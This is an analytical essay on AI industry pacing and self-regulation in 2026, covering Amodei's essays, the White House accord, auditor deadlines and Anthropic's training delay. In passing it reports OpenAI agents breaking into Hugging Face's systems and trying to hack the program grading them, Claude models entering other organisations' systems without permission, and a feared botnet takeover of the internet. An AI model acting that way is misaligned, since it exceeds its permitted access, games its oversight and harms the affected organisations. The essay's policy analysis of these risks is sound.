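The sequence began on 12 September with *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. He gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been improving much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The second was that a group of OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems. Amodei compared the agents to a fanatical collective because they sacrificed themselves for the group's success and tried to hack the program that was grading them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could use a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, to take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

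Amodei used "pacing" to mean that companies could keep training models but should take enough time to make each one safe and let outside evaluators confirm that they had. He thought a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak to deceive anyone or attack a computer, and researchers would have had little to study. Today's models give researchers plenty to study, and he argued that if slowing down gave them even an extra year or two, they could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong.

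His plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take in strict order:

1. Every frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators the same kind of continuing access that an employee has. The evaluators check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and help assess how it trains its models as well as the finished products.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. Amodei acknowledged that some of this would be legally difficult without government support.
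3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators immediately, whatever its competitors did. This was a sensible first step, because a company that has promised to hold back as long as its competitors do needs a way to know whether they are holding back.

Amodei also wrote that if the democracies slowed down by themselves, they could give up no more than their companies' lead over authoritarian governments, chiefly China's, or Chinese projects would overtake them. If American companies are eight months ahead, for example, they can't give researchers an extra year unless Chinese companies slow down too.

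The race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman gives the same result. If losing is as bad for a team as a disaster (enmity e = 1), the leader can choose a safety level no higher than its lead without tempting its rival to overtake. If e falls to 0.5, this limit doubles. In the model, an agreement that halved each country's fear of losing would therefore raise the limit as much as doubling the American lead.

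In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) described his third step as seeking coordination with China while "holding the line on export controls" for AI chips. These controls may lengthen the US lead, but may also make the Chinese government more afraid of losing and less willing to slow down.

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but argues that Amodei asserted the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrated it. Bauschard asks which capabilities China would lead in, by how much and for how long, and how a small advantage in AI models would turn into military domination. These are reasonable questions. If a short Chinese lead would do little harm, American companies could reasonably slow down more than Amodei's limit allows.

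### Nine hours of agreement

Three of Amodei's competitors responded to his essay within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). The essay appeared at 10 a.m. An hour later Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX and its AI business, wrote "Dario is right", although he had stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown. At 12:30 p.m. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, called the direction correct but said that the details needed work.

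The posts expressed agreement but contained no date, no limit on training and no promise to admit evaluators. Berkowitz wondered whether the companies even agreed on what "slow" meant. Altman made a more substantial concession in an interview released the same day, when he said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do.

The companies may have been sincerely worried, but they also had political reasons to speak up. The midterm elections were 51 days away, members of Congress were asking the House speaker to keep them in session to deal with AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to ban the most advanced systems. Berkowitz suggested that putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others.

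Late that night David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know that this was either an election-season trick or "just another bid for regulatory capture", an attempt to obtain rules that favour the companies they are supposed to restrain. He had argued all day that a slowdown would let America's adversaries catch up, so he probably didn't want the companies to accept.

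The dare was partly fair, because a company that gives up something valuable is easier to believe than one that only posts its agreement. But a company can honestly want everyone to slow down and still refuse to go first, just as a herder on Hardin's pasture can honestly support smaller herds for everyone and still keep all his own cows until the vote.

Dave Karpf objected more to Amodei as the source of the idea than to the idea itself. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with him that commercial competition makes the dangers worse. But Anthropic was winning the race at the time, preparing to sell shares, and boasting of a potential market of $30 trillion. Karpf doubted that the industry should police itself at all, let alone at a pace set by its leader. This objection holds even if Amodei is sincere, because a slowdown that keeps every company in its present position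 benefits the leader. It would carry less weight against a limit chosen by a body in which no one company or kind of member could decide alone.

Governments were less united than the companies. White reported in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that policymakers around the world had mixed reactions and were still divided over how to balance safety and innovation. Six days after the essay appeared, chatbot subscribers sued four of the companies for allegedly agreeing to slow down.

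### The accord of 29 September

The companies next produced a joint document, but it didn't mention speed. A source told Semafor that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, began thinking about a pledge at a White House state dinner the week before the signing (Gold, 2026, *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*). *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) adds that the dinner was for President Xi of China and that Zuckerberg reportedly wrote the draft himself.

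President Trump published the result on 29 September as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using his new name for AI. It is also known as the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. New Vision's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026), a report by the news agency AFP, put its length at under 400 words. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four things that each company should have:

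1. Internal controls that monitor what a model can do and how well it is aligned, both in training and in use. These cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and companies should also make sure that their models do not hack or enter technical systems "in unintended ways".
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work.
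4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and good practice. They accepted that lawmakers might eventually make the measures law, but committed to them either way.

Large companies already oversee their accounts in much this way, with internal checks, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord's arrangement helps safety staff by giving them a route to the board if executives won't listen. On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI had ignored employees' security concerns months before its agents broke into Hugging Face. But an auditor under the accord would assess controls that the company designed for itself, whereas a financial auditor checks a company's books against accounting rules that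 the company did not write.

The sentence about hacking shows the companies learning from accidents. Before the six companies adopted it, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed incidents in which models got beyond their test environments, and Mascellino counts four cases of Claude models entering other organisations' systems without permission. The companies adopted the rule 70 days after OpenAI's disclosure, while climbing-equipment makers took 39 days to issue their warning about lanyards. Users could act on that warning at once, but the accord calls for companies to prevent unintended hacking without specifying how.

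The accord omits much of Amodei's plan. In his second essay, he wrote that it advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators. That description is generous, because a company could satisfy the third commitment by hiring an auditor for a two-week visit, whereas embedded evaluators would have an employee's access all year. The accord promises checks on the work, but none of its four commitments limits the rate of progress, even though it came 17 days after a call to slow down. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves", and The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that Trump promised to support the rapid building of data centres.

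Microsoft and Amazon sent representatives to the White House but did not sign. Both had signed the pledges of 2023 and 2024, so a general dislike of voluntary commitments does not easily explain why they did not sign this time. All six signatories are American, which leaves out the Chinese companies whose progress was supposed to limit any slowdown.

No company faces a penalty for breaking the accord. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the developers' "tremendous self-policing", as Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Trump said the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA could deal with people who use AI for harm. He did not name the Federal Trade Commission, which may be able to treat a company's broken promise as deception.

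### Supporters and critics of the accord

The signatories described the accord as a beginning. Zuckerberg told reporters that it "isn't the only thing we will ever do". Huang said there was no conflict between innovation and safety and that the developers were "moving together as one". Amodei was more reserved, saying that AI had very real risks and that how to address them was still under discussion.

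Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that generally prefers markets to regulation, called the framework "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation, but warned that it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered (Londono, 2026, *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*). A good argument for this view is that six fierce competitors accepted the same four duties within three weeks of the first essay, while Congress had not agreed on anything. The House speaker, Mike Johnson, told reporters that technical progress had made the proposals of an earlier congressional task force obsolete.

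Alex Pascal, who directs the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society at Harvard, thought the whole approach was wrong. Duball quotes him arguing that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race can reduce the danger, because the American people suffer the consequences of the developers' unsafe decisions. In the compliance model, his point is that h is much smaller than H, and the accord does not change either value.

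Avani Desai, the chief executive of Schellman, a company that assesses cybersecurity, raised the most practical objection. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, pointed out that the accord requires an independent assessment without defining who may carry it out, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. A developer could hire a firm, agree on a narrow scope and receive a favourable report. The firm might even have helped design the controls it was assessing. Customers could then mistake a limited check for approval of the whole system.

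Desai wants minimum qualifications for assessors, published methods, disclosure of business relationships and independent reviews of assessors' work. She also wants reports to state clearly what the assessors did not examine. Schellman sells accredited AI audits, so it would gain from such rules, and her article discloses this. Her criticism of the text is still correct, as anyone can check by reading the short text. Her interest matters more in judging her remedy. Formal accreditation would be easy for an established audit firm but might exclude a small nonprofit such as METR, even though METR's staff may know more about how models misbehave. Desai recommends accreditation only "where appropriate", and says that technical evaluators and professional auditors each have skills the other group lacks.

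### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November, Anthropic partly accepted Sacks's dare. In his second essay, Amodei announced the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage in which a model learns from a huge collection of text and other data. Anthropic would use the time to improve security and alignment, and continue its smaller-scale research. Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the decision.

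Anthropic also pledged not to release new frontier models to the general public until it had better filters against misuse, and to wait 14 days before using any new frontier model for research into making models more capable. It called the waiting period an experiment.

Amodei presented these actions as first steps towards following a law he wanted Congress to pass. The law would require companies to assess risks, submit to testing and audits, and accept embedded evaluators. It would also impose a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement and regulate the pace of frontier AI development more generally. Parekh describes Anthropic's 14-day wait as a small version of the speed limit, already in effect at the company.

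A 14-day waiting period would slow progress only a little at first, but more as AI research sped up, as a speed limit should. Suppose researchers using a new model take 90 days to build its successor. The wait would stretch the cycle to 104 days and slow progress by about 13 per cent. If better AI later cut those 90 days to 7, the wait would stretch each cycle to 21 days and slow progress by two thirds. The company could not get through more than 26 generations in a year, however fast the models worked. In practice the rule would slow progress by less than this, because researchers could keep using the previous model while they waited, and Anthropic decides for itself which models count as new.

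The training delay probably gave the world very little extra time. The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, modelled the delay in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) and estimated that it postponed dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, or about one day for every two or three weeks of Anthropic's delay.

An invented example shows how a long delay can have such a small effect. If Anthropic would have built a dangerous system on 1 June and its closest rival on 4 June, a six-week delay at Anthropic alone would postpone the first such system by three days. If both companies waited six weeks, it would be postponed by six weeks. The forecasters' model is surely more complicated, and nobody can predict such dates to the day. But the example shows why Sacks's dare was a better test of sincerity than of usefulness, and why Amodei wants the companies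 to coordinate.

The forecasters' estimate supports Anthropic's reasoning in February, when it dropped its promise to pause alone. Nine months later, Anthropic still slowed down alone, without having promised to. This gave the world a few days and Anthropic six weeks for security work that might matter more than the delay. Anthropic can end the delay whenever it likes, although the METR employees in its offices would be well placed to notice if training began early.

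Amodei expects a lone example to spread in another way, according to a theory he calls the "Race to the Top". When people accept a job at Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. After a few candidates do, he writes, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He admits that the method works best for the leading company, and that leading speeds up the whole field.

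This is plausible for practices that are easy to copy, such as publishing a safety report. A six-week delay is much harder to copy. The essay's only evidence for the theory is Amodei's own experience of recruiting, and the autumn's events give it modest support at best. The accord spread the idea of outside evaluators in a weaker form, and its signatories' December commitments did not include a delay.

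The second essay also had a cooler reception than the first. Terry (2026) reported in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, an article in the conservative magazine National Review, that the essay's proposals were received coldly outside Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complained that Amodei asserted without argument that AI would turn out well if everyone did their jobs. Mowshowitz also noted that OpenAI said it wanted to pace the frontier too.

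Anthropic's motives are hard to judge from the timing. It announced the delay 12 days after the statement calling it "not a safe AI company" came out. Public criticism may have pushed it to act, or it may already have been planning the delay for weeks.

### Dates for the auditors

When the six companies signed the accord, they set no dates for carrying it out. In early December they met the government's AI task force, known as the Super Intelligence Force, which Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the deadlines that each company accepted:

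| What each company will do | By the end of |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | December 2026 |
| Publish a dated plan for technical safety controls | December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum standards of its own for the controls | January 2027 |
| Aim to have a committee of independent directors meet and check compliance | January 2027 |

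The dates make these pledges much easier to check. Until December, a company that had not hired an auditor could say it was still looking. From 1 January, a journalist can ask each of the six companies who its auditor is. The last commitment is weaker than the others because a company need only "aim" to hold the meeting.

The deadlines require each company to hire its auditor a month before it must have any standards for the auditor to apply. Some auditors may spend January helping to write those standards, which would create the conflict of interest that Desai warned about. Stan also points out that the companies set no date for the auditors to finish their work. A company could therefore meet every deadline in the table without anyone having examined a model.

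The companies also haven't said who would settle a disagreement. In Desai's example, an evaluator finds a serious weakness in a model's security, and the developer disputes the finding or tries to narrow the scope of the report. Under the accord, both sides would take their case to a committee of the developer's own directors. In Valencia's water court, by contrast, the officer from the canal in question takes no part in the decision. The task force could perhaps hear such disputes, but nobody has announced that it will, and companies might hesitate to bring technical arguments to officials who can also keep a model off the market.

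Meanwhile, some of the same companies were signing other pledges. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft had agreed to the Dumfries House Principles. The Ditchley Foundation, a British nonprofit, drafted the ten principles after King Charles III invited developers to a meeting in Scotland. Microsoft's signature suggests that it was willing to accept at least one safety code. A shooter who visits a new club finds the same rule book there, but an AI company can now choose among several sets of pledges and point to whichever it has kept.

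### Scoring the episode

The table rates the signatories on the parts that a working code needs. The ratings are judgements of what the companies had set up or promised by 6 December 2026.

| Part of a code | Rating | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Partial | Six major developers signed, including the four whose leaders had backed a slower pace. Microsoft and Amazon attended without signing, as Stan reported, and no foreign developer took part. |
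| Rule-making | Partial | A member wrote the draft, and the companies agreed to meet regularly on standards. Each still writes its own controls, and they have announced no way to vote on or amend a common rule. |
| Monitoring | Partial | All six promised to hire auditors by 31 December, and METR already has staff inside Anthropic. Desai found no definition of an adequate auditor, and no audit has a completion date. |
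| Sanctions | None | Duball found no enforcement mechanism. Any pressure has to come from outside, through lawsuits, regulators or public criticism. |
| Dispute resolution | None | The four commitments in Mascellino include no neutral person or body to decide whether a company has broken its word. |
| Shared risk | Weak | OpenAI's accident helped to bring the companies together, but most of those exposed to the next one are outsiders, and no signatory agreed to help pay for another's accident. |

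The rating for shared risk might have been higher if courts had already made an accident expensive. OpenAI faces a class action over the break-in at Hugging Face. The plaintiffs' lawyers rely on a Californian law against computer intrusion and argue that the agents' independence is no excuse. Anthropic warned investors in its share prospectus that it might face "significant and unpredictable legal claims". A large award against OpenAI would raise h for every developer that runs agents, but the increase would come from the courts rather than the accord.

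The lack of sanctions also weakens the monitoring. In the compliance model, even perfect detection deters nobody if the sanction, S, is zero. An auditor's report can still hurt a company if customers, investors or a regulator read it, but under the accord the reports go to the board, and none of the four commitments requires a company to publish them.

It may have been too early for scores, since the accord was less than ten weeks old. The AI companies have moved faster than the chemical industry, whose Responsible Care program began in 1989 but did not require independent audits until 2005. The accord's signatories promised outside audits from the start. Nuclear utilities also moved quickly, founding their institute in the same year as the Three Mile Island accident. But the utilities created one body with its own inspectors and standards, while each AI company will hire an auditor to check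 it against its own standards. That is closer to the certification that Responsible Care added in 2005, which had no discernible effect on its members' pollution.

The companies could improve two of the ratings by February without a new law or agreement. Each could publish its auditor's name, what the auditor may examine and the date of the first report. It could also include in its January standards at least one test result that would make it hold back a model. Outsiders could then see whether a company had broken its own rule, which is almost impossible under the accord's present wording.
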